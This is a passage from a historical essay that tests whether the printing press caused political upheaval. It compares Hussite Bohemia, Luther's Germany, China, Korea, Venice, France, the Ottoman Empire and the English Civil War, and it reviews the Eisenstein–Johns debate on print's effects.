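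The Hussites spread their ideas much as Luther's followers did, except that everything had to be sung, spoken, painted or copied by hand. The movement centered on Prague's Bethlehem Chapel, which could hold 3,000 people and where Hus preached in Czech. Its walls were covered with hymns, insulting pictures and quotations from reformers, according to Hübner (2024) in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. In 1412 students paraded through Prague with one of them dressed as a prostitute and offering mock indulgences to the crowd. People who couldn't read learned songs and slogans by heart. *Art and Propaganda in Hussite Bohemia* warns against crediting preachers alone, because these other methods mattered too. According to Perett (2018), in *Preachers, partisans, and rebellious religion*, teaching theology to lay people in their own language, and shouting about it in the streets, created a new kind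 of public engagement that outlasted the Hussites.

Many conditions besides good propaganda favored the revolt. Authority in Bohemia was already badly divided when Hus began to preach. Between 1378 and 1417, two and then three rival popes claimed to lead the Church. The Church owned about a third of the land in Bohemia, which gave nobles a reason to want reform. Hübner also cites plague, economic decline, and a king who was quarreling with his barons, his archbishop and his own relatives. In many towns, Czech speakers were competing with German-speaking elites.

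### Did the Hussites stay regional because they lacked print?

Defenders of the press have an old answer to the Hussite example. Christianity Today's *Without printing, would there have been a Protestant Reformation?* quotes John Foxe, a sixteenth-century English Protestant, who wrote that the pope had silenced Hus by force but could never silence the press. *Western Christendom Disrupted* (2013), a chapter of Elizabeth Eisenstein's book on the printing revolution, opens with a scholarly version by the historian A. G. Dickens. Dickens thought a revolution as large as Luther's could hardly have succeeded without the press, and contrasted it with the Waldensians and the followers of the English theologian John Wyclif. The quoted passage does not mention the Hussites, whom neither pope nor emperor managed to suppress.

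There is something to this argument. The Hussites won few supporters in the other lands of the Bohemian crown, such as Silesia and Lusatia, which stayed Catholic until the Lutheran Reformation. They did try to reach foreigners, with manifestos in Latin and German, and Hübner traces one from 1420 as far as Ulm in southern Germany. But scribes could not match the speed or the volume of the press. Andrew Pettegree, in *Print and the Reformation* (2017), explains that a printer could reset a pamphlet and have it on sale in two days. By April 1521, when Luther appeared before the emperor at Worms, printers had issued 615 editions of his works. Pettegree believes this publicity prevented the Church from quietly getting rid of him. (The Church did get rid of Hus, but his death started the revolt.)

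But the Hussites had other reasons to stay regional. Their movement was closely tied to the Czech language and resentment of Germans. When Jiří became king, a chronicler rejoiced that God had freed the Czechs from German kings. More copies of that message would probably not have won over Saxony or Austria, especially after Hussite armies had raided both. Ideas could also cross Europe in manuscript if the right people wanted them. Wyclif's writings traveled from England to Prague, where they influenced Hus and his colleagues so strongly that the archbishop burned the books.

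Printers set up in Prague, Brno, Kutná Hora and other towns after 1468, but the Hussite church still did not spread abroad in the half century before Luther. This counts only weakly against the idea that a shortage of copies was the main obstacle to its spread, because by then the radicals had lost and the moderates mostly wanted to be left alone.

So print may well help explain why Luther's revolt crossed so many borders and Hus's did not. But that concerns only how far a revolt spread, and a large and lasting revolt was possible without print. The two movements also differed in that the emperor faced an Ottoman threat in Luther's time, and two cases are too few to tell how much each difference mattered.

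### China and Korea

Printing is much older in East Asia than in Europe. Rubin acknowledges this in a footnote and sets it aside, which is reasonable in a study of cities in central and western Europe. But a general claim about printing and political order has to include East Asia.

The oldest surviving printed book with a date is a Chinese copy of the Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, from 868. Its printer carved each page into a wooden block. Around the 1040s an artisan named Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay, but blocks remained more practical for a script with thousands of characters. Publishers could also store the blocks easily and print more copies whenever buyers appeared. By the late sixteenth century China had a large commercial trade in cheap books.

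China had plenty of upheaval too. A huge rebellion under Huang Chao broke out within a decade of the printing of the Diamond Sutra, and the Tang dynasty fell in 907. Historians of China generally blame famine, taxes and overly powerful generals rather than printing, though the same sequence in Europe would probably have been credited to the press. They give similar explanations for the fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644. The dynasties changed, but the system of an emperor governing through officials chosen by examination survived until the early twentieth century. Printing probably helped it survive, because the state used the press to distribute the Confucian classics that candidates had to study. China also had no equivalent of the Catholic Church, a single body whose authority depended on controlling doctrine, for pamphleteers to attack.

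Korea had the technology closest to Gutenberg's. The oldest surviving book printed with movable metal type is Korean and dates from 1377, more than seventy years before his press. The reigning dynasty fell fifteen years later, but to a general's coup unrelated to books. The new dynasty set up a royal type foundry in 1403 and lasted until 1910, through foreign invasions and several palace coups. Most of its metal-type editions were small and went to officials and scholars, who read classical Chinese, so a Korean peasant in 1450 was no more likely to own a printed tract than a Bohemian peasant in 1420.

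Korea did not have cheap mass printing, so it is weak evidence about its effects. It does show that inventing the machine is not enough to overturn political order, because printing can remain a tool of the court if the court owns the type and few people buy books. China is harder to reconcile with the view that print undermines governments, since it had cheap books and many publishers.

### Venice, France and the German exception

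Venice had the same printing technology as the German cities, a similar alphabet and the same Church. Its first press opened in 1469, and by 1500 it probably produced more books than any other city in Europe. Some Venetians became interested in Protestant ideas, and in 1547 the government set up a tribunal to prosecute heresy. Yet Venice stayed Catholic, even when its government defied a papal interdict in 1606, and the republic lasted until Napoleon ended it in 1797.

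This is less surprising given what early printers sold. About half of the books printed in Europe between 1450 and 1520 were biblical texts, sermons, service books or works of devotion, according to Pettegree, who describes the Catholic Church as the printers' most reliable customer. Indulgences were the best business, because a printer could produce thousands of one-page certificates for a single client who paid cash. Melchior Lotter of Leipzig printed the manual for the indulgence campaign that offended Luther, and a few years later he was printing Luther's works. Printers like Lotter would work for either side, so the effect of having printers in a city depended on who was buying and what the authorities allowed.

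Pettegree and Hall (2004), in *The Reformation and the Book*, doubt that the German experience applies to the rest of Europe. They surveyed publishing across the continent and found that regional book trades were organized in radically different ways, which made controversial works easier to publish in some places than in others. They concluded that France, which they examined in detail, differed from Germany in almost every respect. Philip Benedict's 2010 review of Pettegree's essay collection, *The French Book and the European Book World*, explains the argument more fully. On the eve of the Reformation, no other country had a network of presses as dense and decentralized as the Holy Roman Empire's, or as many artists who could illustrate a pamphlet. Illegal tracts could therefore multiply faster there than anywhere else.

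In France, which had fewer such artists, songs did more than pictures to spread Protestant ideas. Between 1539 and 1560, most Protestant books in French came from Geneva, and peddlers carried them over the mountains in baskets. In 1561 and 1562, as the country slid into civil war, Protestant presses multiplied inside the kingdom. Over the following decade they produced more than four out of five Protestant books in French.

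Pettegree's account of the Norman city of Caen suggests that the surge in printing of 1561 was partly a result of the crisis, although the dates alone could make the presses look like the cause of the war. Printers there took advantage of congregations that were already growing rapidly and of controls that were already weakening. The smuggled books may have helped those congregations to form, so print could still have contributed to the war. France had decades of religious war, but its monarchy stayed Catholic.

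The Low Countries offer a neater comparison because they had the same ruler as the Empire, Charles V. In Germany, princes and free cities could shelter Luther's printers, but in the Low Countries Charles ruled directly and permitted no Lutheran preaching. Early public interest in reform faded there, and many evangelicals conformed or fled. Pettegree says Luther's own indifference also contributed to this. The revolt against Habsburg rule came a generation later, with the help of exiles who had been printing in the German port of Emden.

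### The Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire is the usual example of a state that resisted printing. The Ottomans knew about the press early, since Jewish immigrants opened one in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians followed in the 1560s. But the first press licensed to print Turkish, which then used the Arabic script, didn't publish its first book until 1729.

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) argues that the sultans restricted printing to protect their legitimacy. Religious scholars taught by word of mouth and told people that the sultan had a right to rule, which made taxes easier to collect. Printed books would have weakened the scholars' hold on knowledge and so made them less useful to the sultan.

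The paper expresses this in a simple model. Let *θ* stand for the most productive use of the press that the ruler permits, where *θ* = 1 means no printing. Output is proportional to *θ*, and the share the ruler can collect is proportional to *e*^(*γθ*), so his revenue is proportional to *θe*^(*γθ*). If printing damages his legitimacy, *γ* is negative, and revenue rises until *θ* reaches −1/*γ* and then falls. Suppose unrestricted printing would double output, so *θ* could be as high as 2. The ruler would allow it freely if *γ* were above −0.5, ban it if *γ* were below −1, and permit only some uses in between. At *γ* = −0.8, for example, he would stop at *θ* = 1.25.

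In Europe, the argument goes, kings already relied less on the Church for their legitimacy, so *γ* was closer to zero. Suppressing the press would also have been harder, because a printer could move to a rival state. The model fits the Ottomans' enthusiasm for guns, since guns made it easier to collect taxes by force. But nobody has measured *γ*; Coşgel and colleagues infer it from history, and almost any policy toward printing would fit some value of it.

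It is not even certain that the sultans banned printing. Many histories mention an edict of 1485, renewed in 1515 on pain of death, but Coşgel and colleagues concede that its authenticity is not well established. A scholar reported the edict in the early twentieth century, and a critic soon objected that the scholar could not have seen it, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. Coşgel and colleagues still think some severe restriction existed, partly because the decree that licensed the first Turkish press contained a promise that printing would "not again be hidden."

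Kathryn Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story of the ban as a rumor that began among early modern Europeans, spread to nineteenth-century Ottomans, and became standard among twentieth-century historians. She concludes that the available sources do not support the claim of a ban, and Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman sultans ban print?* (2023) reproduces that conclusion. She also objects to asking why the Ottomans failed to print, because scholars who ask this assume that print would have revolutionized Ottoman society, which is the point in dispute.

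Events after 1729 fit her doubts fairly well. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. Turkish presses in Istanbul published only 33 books in the rest of the eighteenth century. If a ban had been holding back strong demand, permission to print should have produced many more. The license did exclude religious works, probably the easiest kind to sell, until 1802. But even after that restriction ended, the industry grew quickly only in the 1830s, when the state began to publish on a large scale. Low literacy and low incomes seem at least as much to blame for the delay as sultans' fear of printing.

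If Coşgel and colleagues are right, the Ottoman case is not an independent test of whether print causes upheaval, because rulers kept the press out where they expected it to do the most harm. If Schwartz is right, the empire was simply a society that printed little for a long time. It was not especially calm during that time. Soldiers deposed and killed Sultan Osman II in 1622, and a popular revolt overthrew Ahmed III in 1730, a year after the press he had licensed issued its first book. The press is very unlikely to have caused the 1730 revolt, since it had produced only a handful of expensive volumes.

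### Which claims survive

| Case | Printing | Political order |
|---|---|---|
| Bohemia, 1419–1436 | None | Civil war, disputed throne, Church loses most of its land |
| German lands, from 1517 | Dense, under many rulers | Many cities and princes leave the Church |
| France, from 1562 | Extensive, with Protestant works at first smuggled in | Civil wars, but the monarchy stays Catholic |
| Venice, 1469–1797 | Among the largest in Europe | Republic and Church survive |
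| China, from the ninth century | Extensive, mostly from woodblocks | Dynasties fall, imperial system survives |
| Korea, 1403–1910 | Metal type, largely run by the court | Dynasty survives |
| Ottoman Empire, before 1729 | Almost none in Arabic script | Sultans overthrown, dynasty survives |

Printing is not sufficient to overturn a political order, since it did not do so in Venice or, over a longer period, in China. Nor is it necessary for a great religious revolt, since the Hussites in Bohemia revolted without it. Luther's revolt might still have needed printing, because a movement with less united support from the nobility, or with more borders to cross, could depend on print in a way that the Hussites did not.

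The table also fits a more modest claim, that printing makes upheaval more likely where authority is already divided. In the Empire, a printer expelled by one ruler could find work under another, and some rulers had their own reasons to protect Luther. Venice, by contrast, had one government, and Charles V could act much more freely in the Low Countries than in Germany. But Bohemia had divided authority and a revolt with no printing at all, so the division may explain most of the upheaval. Italy also fits the claim poorly, because it had many rival states and many presses but no Reformation. Perhaps Italian rulers had too much to gain from a pope who was also their neighbor. If so, what mattered was whether rulers were willing to shelter dissenters, and the number of separate governments was only a rough guide to that.

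## Pamphlets and the English Civil War

In 1640 England had one king and one established Church, and the Crown kept almost all printing in London, where it could watch the printers. English printers therefore had little of the protection that fragmentation had given Luther's printers. Yet within nine years Parliament had defeated Charles I in a civil war, beheaded him and abolished the monarchy, which is a regime breakdown by any definition.

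In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond uses the English Civil War as a parallel for what AI may do to states. He concedes that the war's immediate causes were complex but says that the "macro story is one of disruptive technological change." The printing press was nearly two centuries old by then, but Hammond argues that the war came just as printed output was taking off, and that cheap print let religious radicals find like-minded people and organize against the Church. If the rise in printed output caused the crisis, the rise should have started before royal authority collapsed.

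### The order of events

The crisis began in Scotland, which Charles ruled as a separate kingdom. In 1637 he imposed a new prayer book there, and congregations rioted. The next year many Scots signed a National Covenant to defend their own form of worship. Charles twice tried to subdue the Covenanters by force, and in August 1640 their army occupied Newcastle. Charles had governed England without a Parliament for eleven years, then called one that spring and dismissed it after three weeks. Now he needed money that only Parliament could grant, so he called another, the Long Parliament, which met on 3 November 1640.

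Until then, printers worked under a double system of control, which *Principle and Politics in Milton's Areopagitica* (Dobranski, 2012) describes. A government censor, often a clergyman, had to license each text, and the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, then had to approve and register it. Two royal courts, Star Chamber and High Commission, could punish anyone who published sedition. Licensing began to fail once Parliament met, and Parliament abolished both courts the following summer.

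| Year | Politics | Control of the press | Surviving titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1637 | Scots riot against the prayer book | Star Chamber tightens the rules | About 600 |
| 1639 | Charles's first campaign against the Scots | Rules still in force | 625 |
| 1640 | Scots take Newcastle; Long Parliament meets | Licensing begins to fail | 848 |
| 1641 | Parliament has the king's chief minister executed; Ireland revolts | Parliament abolishes Star Chamber and High Commission (July) | 2,034 |
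| 1642 | Civil war begins (August) | Parliament issues two stopgap orders | 3,666 |
| 1643 | War continues | Parliament restores licensing (June) | Below the 1642 peak |

Legal controls over the press collapsed in 1641, according to Mendle's *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (1995). Hammond puts this about two years too late, writing that they "all but collapsed in 1643," when Parliament was already trying to rebuild them. On 14 June 1643 the Commons sent the Lords an ordinance against "the Abuse in Printing" (British History Online, *House of Lords Journal Volume 6*). It brought back licensing, with Presbyterian censors instead of the bishops' men. Many printers ignored the new law, so the market stayed largely unregulated, as Hammond says. Dobranski notes that publishers registered only 20 percent of the books and pamphlets that appeared in 1644.

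The mistake matters because a collapse of controls in 1643 could not have caused a war that began in August 1642. The correct date fits Hammond's theory better in one way, since the presses then had at least a year of freedom before the fighting. But it also shows that political change came before press freedom. Parliament abolished Star Chamber because members hated how Charles had used it, not because printers had overwhelmed it with pamphlets. Parliament could do this because a Scottish army had left Charles dependent on it.

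### What the title counts measure

The number of surviving titles rose almost sixfold between 1639 and 1642, but whether a pamphlet survived depended partly on the crisis itself. Most people threw cheap pamphlets away. George Thomason, a London bookseller, began collecting them systematically when the Long Parliament met, according to Fortescue's *Catalogue of the Pamphlets, Books, Newspapers, and Manuscripts* (1908). Until 1661, he tried to get everything issued in London and as much as he could from elsewhere. *Collecting Revolution* (Peacey, 2024) puts his collection at about 24,000 items.

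Thomason's collection is a poor guide to how fast printing grew at the start of the crisis. He acquired 22 items from 1640 and more than 2,000 from 1642, according to the historian Christopher Hill's essay *The printing explosion 1640-1660*, reposted on libcom.org in 2026. His holdings are about ninety times larger for the later year, but more than 800 titles from 1640 survive when other libraries' holdings are included.

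The English Short Title Catalogue reduces this problem by combining the holdings of many libraries, but does not remove it, because Thomason's pamphlets are in the catalogue too. *A Quantitative Study of History in the English Short-Title Catalogue (ESTC), 1470–1800* (Lahti, Ilomäki and Tolonen, 2015) analyzed the catalogue's 50,766 entries on history. It found a large peak in the 1640s and attributes it partly to Thomason's collecting and partly to a real increase in pamphlets.

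Nobody knows what share of titles has survived from each year, but an invented example shows how much uneven survival could exaggerate the rise in output. If 30 percent of the titles from 1639 survive and 60 percent of those from 1642, printers issued about 2,080 titles in the first year and 6,110 in the second. Output would then have tripled, while the number of surviving titles rose sixfold. Still, Thomason was already collecting in 1641, so the start of his collection can't explain the further 80 percent rise between 1641 and 1642.

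Counting titles also exaggerates how much printing grew. In the common quarto format, one sheet of paper made eight pages, so the paper for one 400-page book could make fifty short pamphlets. Lahti and colleagues estimated paper use by assuming that printers made 1,000 copies of each edition. For works on history, they found that exponential growth came in the eighteenth century, long after the Civil War. Their assumption probably understates printing in the 1640s somewhat, since printers made up to 10,000 copies of the most popular pamphlets. Even so, Hammond's timing depends on whether one counts titles or paper.

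Some of the writing was not new, either, so opinions that had only become visible could seem to have spread suddenly. Hill warns that the sudden outburst of publication creates "optical illusions," because authors had held work back for fear of the censors or had passed it around in manuscript. Mendle points out that three of the unlicensed books the Stationers' Company complained about in March 1641 were reissues of works from well before 1640.

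### Which way the cause ran

The surge seems to have resulted mostly from the political collapse. Surviving titles had stayed at roughly 600 a year throughout the 1630s, according to an extract from Jonathan Healey's history *The Blazing World* in Far Outliers' *Roles of English Print Media in 1640s* (2023). Printers had essentially the same machines in 1642 as in 1639, but the government could no longer punish them, and they had a great deal of news to sell. The illegal printing that the Lords investigated in March 1641 included the charges against Archbishop Laud, orders of a Commons committee and the latest declaration from the Scots.

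Printing surged again eighteen years later, after another government lost control. Oliver Cromwell, who ruled England in the 1650s, enforced the printing laws more effectively, and Thomason considered the pamphlets of those years "few and inconsiderable." In 1658 Thomason wanted to publish an attack on England's "Traytors and Tyrants" but could not find a printer who dared to print it. Cromwell died that September, his government collapsed, and 1659 and 1660 became two of the fullest years in Thomason's collection. Lahti and colleagues also found that history publishing in Edinburgh peaked around several political crises, including the revolution of 1688.

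Print may still have had some influence of its own, despite this reverse causation. *Illicit Printing in Early Modern England*, a doctoral thesis, traces a "North Sea Underground" of opponents of the Crown who printed illegally from about 1604 to 1637. England had no civil war during those years, so forbidden books alone were not enough to start one. But because of this earlier printing, some people already knew how to print in secret when the crisis came.

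David Como's *Secret Printing and the Crisis of 1640* describes a hidden press active in London in 1640 and 1641. It grew out of earlier radical networks, and its founders wanted to spread the Covenanters' propaganda in England. Its tracts defended resistance to rulers and called for the demolition of the Church of England. Richard Overton, who was involved in the press, later became a leader of the Levellers, who demanded religious toleration and a government answerable to the people. It is hard to know how many readers the tracts persuaded. They can't have created the Scottish revolt, which was already three years old, but they may have made English people less willing to fight the Scots.

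Print probably had more effect after Parliament met, when the dispute moved from Westminster to the public. The sociologist David Zaret studied petitions, which had traditionally been private requests to someone in authority. Printed petitions were also addressed to other readers, who might sign or answer them. *Print and Popularity in the Tolerationist Debates of the English Revolution* (The York Historian, 2024) lists Zaret and Peter Lake among the scholars who argue that print created new publics in which people formed political opinions. Peacey's earlier book, *Politicians and Pamphleteers* (2004), examines how politicians sponsored and managed propaganda to shape those opinions.

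Members of Parliament understood that printing their complaints for the public was a serious step. In November 1641 the Commons passed the Grand Remonstrance, a long list of complaints against the king's government, by only 159 votes to 148. When its supporters proposed to print it, opponents were appalled. Sir Edward Dering complained that he had not expected Parliament to "remonstrate downward" and "tell stories to the people."

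Pamphlets may also have helped the king. In November 1640 Charles had too few supporters to fight a civil war. By August 1642 he could raise an army, partly because many people had come to fear religious and social disorder more than they feared him. Healey describes pamphlets about naked Adamites, Anabaptists and worshippers of Saturn. Many of these stories were meant as jokes, but they frightened nervous readers, who might well have turned to the king for protection. But the Irish revolt of October 1641 also divided Parliament, because an army had to be sent to suppress it and many members did not trust Charles to command it. That dispute could have led to war even if there had been far fewer pamphlets.

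Print seems to have mattered more to the course of the war. Hill says that most writers of the period lacked a classical education, and that for the first time anyone could publish if they persuaded a printer there was money in it. Their arguments for toleration and popular government spread while Parliament was deciding what to do with a defeated king. Censorship may have made some of them more radical. Como's *Print, Censorship, and Ideological Escalation in the English Civil War* (2012) uses a cracked ornamental letter to connect the printer Gregory Dexter with anonymous religious works. After the authorities raided Dexter's shop, his name stopped appearing on books. William Walwyn, a future Leveller, soon attacked the licensing law as a tool of the clergy.

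### Population, prices and a bankrupt Crown

The sociologist Jack Goldstone offers a rival explanation that barely depends on the printing press in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). England's population grew from under 3 million in the 1540s to more than 5 million by 1650. Food production did not keep up, so prices rose and wages bought less. Inflation also hurt the Crown, because many of its rents and taxes were fixed by custom while the cost of armies kept rising. More and more sons of the landowning and educated classes competed for a limited number of offices.

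Goldstone combined these pressures in an index of political stress, which he called psi (Ψ):

Ψ = fiscal distress × elite competition × potential for mass mobilization

The last term reflects falling wages, growing towns and a large number of young people. Goldstone multiplies the three terms, so if each rises by half, the stress index Ψ more than triples (1.5³ ≈ 3.4). A hungry population poses much less danger if the state is rich and its elites are united. Goldstone's index for England peaks around 1640. Peter Turchin has since applied the theory to modern states.

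An index that peaks once, before one war, is weak evidence, especially when its designer knew the war's date. Goldstone's comparison with Asia is stronger evidence. The Ottoman Empire and China also had long population growth, rising prices and strained finances. Anatolia had large rebellions from the 1590s, and soldiers and officials in Istanbul deposed and killed Sultan Ibrahim in 1648, less than six months before Charles's execution. In China, unpaid soldiers joined peasant rebels, who took Beijing in 1644 and ended Ming rule there. The Ottomans had almost no printing in Turkish, and China had been printing for centuries, so a takeoff in printing cannot explain why all three states were in crisis at the same time.

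Goldstone's theory also better explains what came next. Population growth slowed or reversed in the later seventeenth century, and he finds that major breakdowns became rarer. English printing did not slow down. Pre-publication censorship ended permanently in 1695, and paper use grew exponentially over the following century, yet the monarchy and Parliament survived. If abundant, uncensored print had been the main danger to the English state, the eighteenth century should have been more unstable than the 1640s. The revolution of 1688 fits Goldstone's theory less well, since it came after population pressure had eased, although it involved far less fighting in England than the Civil War.

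Goldstone's theory is much less useful for explaining why the crisis came when it did. Charles covered his ordinary costs during the peaceful 1630s, and many historians think he could have kept ruling without Parliament if he had not provoked the Scots. Goldstone can reply that a healthy state would have survived a small war with its neighbor. But his index does not predict a riot over a prayer book or a war in which people fought about bishops.

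Print carried the religious quarrel from Edinburgh to London and gave ordinary people a way to follow and join it. It may also help explain why the English briefly replaced their monarchy with a republic, while the Ottomans replaced one sultan with another and the Chinese got a new dynasty. Goldstone argues that ideas have more influence after a state has broken down than before. But China also had cheap print and did not become a republic, and neither China nor the Ottoman Empire had a parliament that could claim to govern without a monarch, so print explains at most part of the difference.

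The two explanations also overlap. Population growth filled London with potential readers and the universities with young men who had poor prospects. It was therefore a confounder, because it could have increased both the demand for pamphlets and the risk of revolt. Several of the pamphlet writers whom Mendle describes were Cambridge dropouts, who fit both Goldstone's theory, as surplus elites, and Hammond's, as people whom cheap print had empowered.

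## The dispute over whether print had effects of its own

Comparing societies with and without printing assumes that print works the same way everywhere. Many historians of the book reject this assumption. They argue that the effects of a press depended on the printers, readers and governments who used it. If they are right, what printing did in Wittenberg is weak evidence of what it did in Venice, and weaker evidence of what radio or the internet would do.

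### Eisenstein's printing revolution

Most of this debate responds to Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). When she began the book in the 1960s, she could find no book or long article that surveyed the consequences of the move from handwritten to printed texts. Her own survey ran to nearly 800 pages and described several ways print changed intellectual life.

One effect Eisenstein attributed to print was dissemination, which let a scholar with many cheap books compare them and notice where they disagreed. Another was standardization, which let readers in distant cities discuss the same page of the same edition. But she gave special importance to preservation, or "fixity." Suppose, for illustration, that scribes garble 1 percent of the passages each time they copy a text. After twenty successive copyings, about 18 percent of the passages will be wrong.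 If a printer instead makes 1,000 copies from one setting of type, every copy is one step from the original. The printer's own mistakes appear in every copy, but readers can report them and the printer can fix them in the next edition. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius improved his atlas with corrections that readers sent him.

Large print runs also protected texts from disappearing. If any one copy has a 1 percent chance of lasting four centuries, a work that exists in ten manuscripts has about a 10 percent chance of surviving, while a work in 1,000 printed copies is almost certain to. (This assumes that copies perish independently, which would not hold if a censor hunted them down.)

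Eisenstein thought print was a precondition of the Reformation as a whole and also helped set it off. She did not think it was the only cause, and her preface rejects single-variable explanations. She also limits her subject to literate elites in a few parts of Western Europe, sets Asia aside, and postpones political questions "for another book." Her work is therefore a weak foundation for a general rule about printing and regime breakdown.

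### Who made printed books trustworthy?

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the historian Adrian Johns argued that people had produced the fixity Eisenstein attributed to the press itself. Early printers often corrected errors partway through a run and bound uncorrected sheets with corrected ones, so copies of one edition could differ. Pirates reprinted popular works carelessly. A buyer could trust a book only if someone vouched for it. In London this was partly the job of the Stationers' Company, which had grown out of a guild of scribes and booksellers older than printing in Europe. The press therefore had not created the institution that helped make its products reliable.

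Johns took one of his main examples from Eisenstein. She had used the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe to show what a scholar could do with accurate printed tables. Johns pointed out how hard Tycho had to work to control his own publications, setting up a private press and a paper mill to do so. Williams (2004), in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*, summarizes Johns's conclusion that printing preserves texts only when people use it in particular ways. Historians therefore have to explain the many cases where fixity failed as well as those where it held.

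Luther had the same trouble as Tycho. In 1524 he complained that printers were corrupting his books and began marking authorized editions with a lamb and a rose. This supports Johns, because readers evidently could not rely on the press alone. But by then the Reformation had been spreading for years, and the unauthorized reprinting that undermined fixity was also the main way Luther's pamphlets got from town to town. Johns's criticism therefore does much more damage to Eisenstein's account of science, which depends on accurate tables, than to the claim that cheap copies helped a revolt to spread.

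Eisenstein and Johns debated in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. In *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* (Eisenstein, 2002), she called Johns's work impressive in many respects and thought they agreed more than reviewers had suggested. According to Williams, her main complaint was that he conflated the spread of workshops in the fifteenth century with the industrialization of printing some four hundred years later, which in her view made the original revolution unrecognizable. She added that a major transformation has consequences whether or not historians pay attention to them.

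Johns responded in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution* (2002). He agreed that the beginning of print culture was among the most important episodes in Western history, and said he wanted to supplement Eisenstein's book rather than replace it. But he thought her approach had trouble accommodating newer research, including studies of how people actually read. Eisenstein closed the exchange with a short reply.

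Much of the disagreement between Eisenstein and Johns comes from their use of different counterfactuals. Eisenstein compares printing with scribal copying, while Johns mostly compares printing under one set of institutions with printing under another. His evidence that London booksellers had to work for their readers' trust bears directly on his comparison. To overturn her conclusion, he would also have to show that scribes could give readers plentiful and reliable texts, which they generally couldn't.

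### One revolution or many

Williams reports that the most common complaint about Eisenstein's book was that it exaggerated the revolutionary aspects of print and played down the gradual ones. In *We are an information revolution species* (2023), Ada Palmer, the historian who regards the computer as a single long revolution, also gives a more gradual account of print. She describes twenty generations of continuous change, with bulky Bibles around 1450, pocket-sized books about forty years later, and networks of news riders and pamphleteers about twenty years after that.

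Part of the delay was commercial. A printer had to buy paper for a whole edition before selling a single copy, and then find several hundred buyers. Dwarkesh Patel's summary of an interview with Palmer, *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, explains that a printer in Venice could reach enough buyers by giving ten copies to each of thirty ship captains. Patel also writes that Gutenberg sold perhaps seven Bibles, which is doubtful, since a letter of 1455 reports that every copy had a buyer. Palmer's claim that Luther's Theses were in print in London within seventeen days also looks wrong. The known editions of 1517 come from German-speaking cities, and Erasmus sent a copy to Thomas More in England as late as the following March.

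These slips don't affect her main point, which is a problem for anyone who blames upheaval on print. If the technology arrived in stages over two centuries, almost any upheaval in that period came soon after one of them. Luther came soon after the pamphlet networks, and the English Civil War came soon after the first newspapers. Because a writer can always find a suitable stage after the fact, the claim is testable only if its proponents specify in advance which stage should matter and how soon. People who regard AI as a "normal technology," one that spreads slowly through existing institutions, need to do the same when they choose a date for its effects to begin.

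### Sermons, pictures and talk

Febvre and Martin ridiculed the idea that the press produced the Reformation, but they still thought books mattered. They doubted that a book alone had often changed anyone's mind. They thought books gave arguments to people who had already converted and encouraged those who were hesitating. They also thought the move from Latin to everyday languages did more to transform European culture than the press, which was one of several factors. On this account, print would have strengthened a movement that already had supporters, and might have done very little in a place without them.

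Robert Scribner, a historian of the German Reformation, shifted attention further from the printed page. Perhaps one German in twenty could read in Luther's day, though the share was much higher in towns. Scribner argued that most people met the new ideas through sermons, hymns, carnival plays and arguments in taverns. His book *For the Sake of Simple Folk* (1981) examines the woodcuts that reformers used as propaganda. Many reused familiar images, showing Luther with a saint's halo, for example, or the pope as a beast from the Book of Revelation. Scribner thought such pictures were better at discrediting the old Church than at teaching the new doctrine.

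Scribner's work usefully corrects the image of Germans converting one at a time by reading pamphlets, but its implications about causes are less clear. His evidence concerns the last step, from the preacher to his listeners, and the sermon could be the same whether the preacher had learned his theology as a student in Wittenberg or from a pamphlet. The woodcuts were also printed, so the contrast between pictures and print is partly between two uses of the press.

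### What technological determinism claims

Critics of Eisenstein often accuse her of technological determinism. The term covers a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both. The political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three senses of it in an essay in the collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994):

| Sense | What it claims | Applied to print |
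|---|---|---|
| Normative | People come to judge everything by efficiency and stop asking whether it is right | Printers and rulers care only about what will sell or save money |
| Unintended consequences | Technologies have effects that nobody planned or can control | Presses that the Church had welcomed for its indulgences soon supplied its enemies |
| Nomological (law-like) | Given the past and the laws of nature, technology can develop in only one way, and it forces society to follow | Once Europe had presses, the Reformation had to come, with or without Luther |

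Bimber thought only the nomological view should be called technological determinism. If a society values efficiency above all else, the results come from its attitudes, which people could change. An effect can also be unintended without being inevitable. By this standard Eisenstein is not a determinist, since she claims only that print had large effects that its inventors did not foresee.

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, came closer to the nomological view. He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. Heilbroner argued first that technologies arrive in a more or less fixed order. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, progress rarely leaps ahead, and experts can predict its general direction. He explained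 the order by arguing that a society can build a machine only if it has the necessary knowledge and its other industries can supply the parts. James Watt's steam engine, for instance, needed accurately made iron cylinders.

Heilbroner's second argument was that a technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision. A steam-powered factory needs people who arrive on time and managers who coordinate them. But he noted that the Soviet Union used much the same machines as capitalist countries, so a steam-mill requires an industrial manager, who need not be a capitalist. He also acknowledged that societies influence which technologies they develop, and he called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James.

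The first argument fits printing fairly well. In Avignon in the 1440s, a metalworker from Prague named Procopius Waldfoghel was teaching "artificial writing" with metal letters, apparently without connection to Gutenberg. Europe would probably have had some kind of press by 1500 even without Gutenberg. The second argument implies that a print shop needs typesetters, capital and customers, which was true in both Catholic Venice and Protestant Wittenberg, but it implies nothing about the customers' religion. Heilbroner expressly left politics out of his essay and confined his claims to Western society since 1700. He thought the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but could not say whether they would serve "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar."

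### The stirrup

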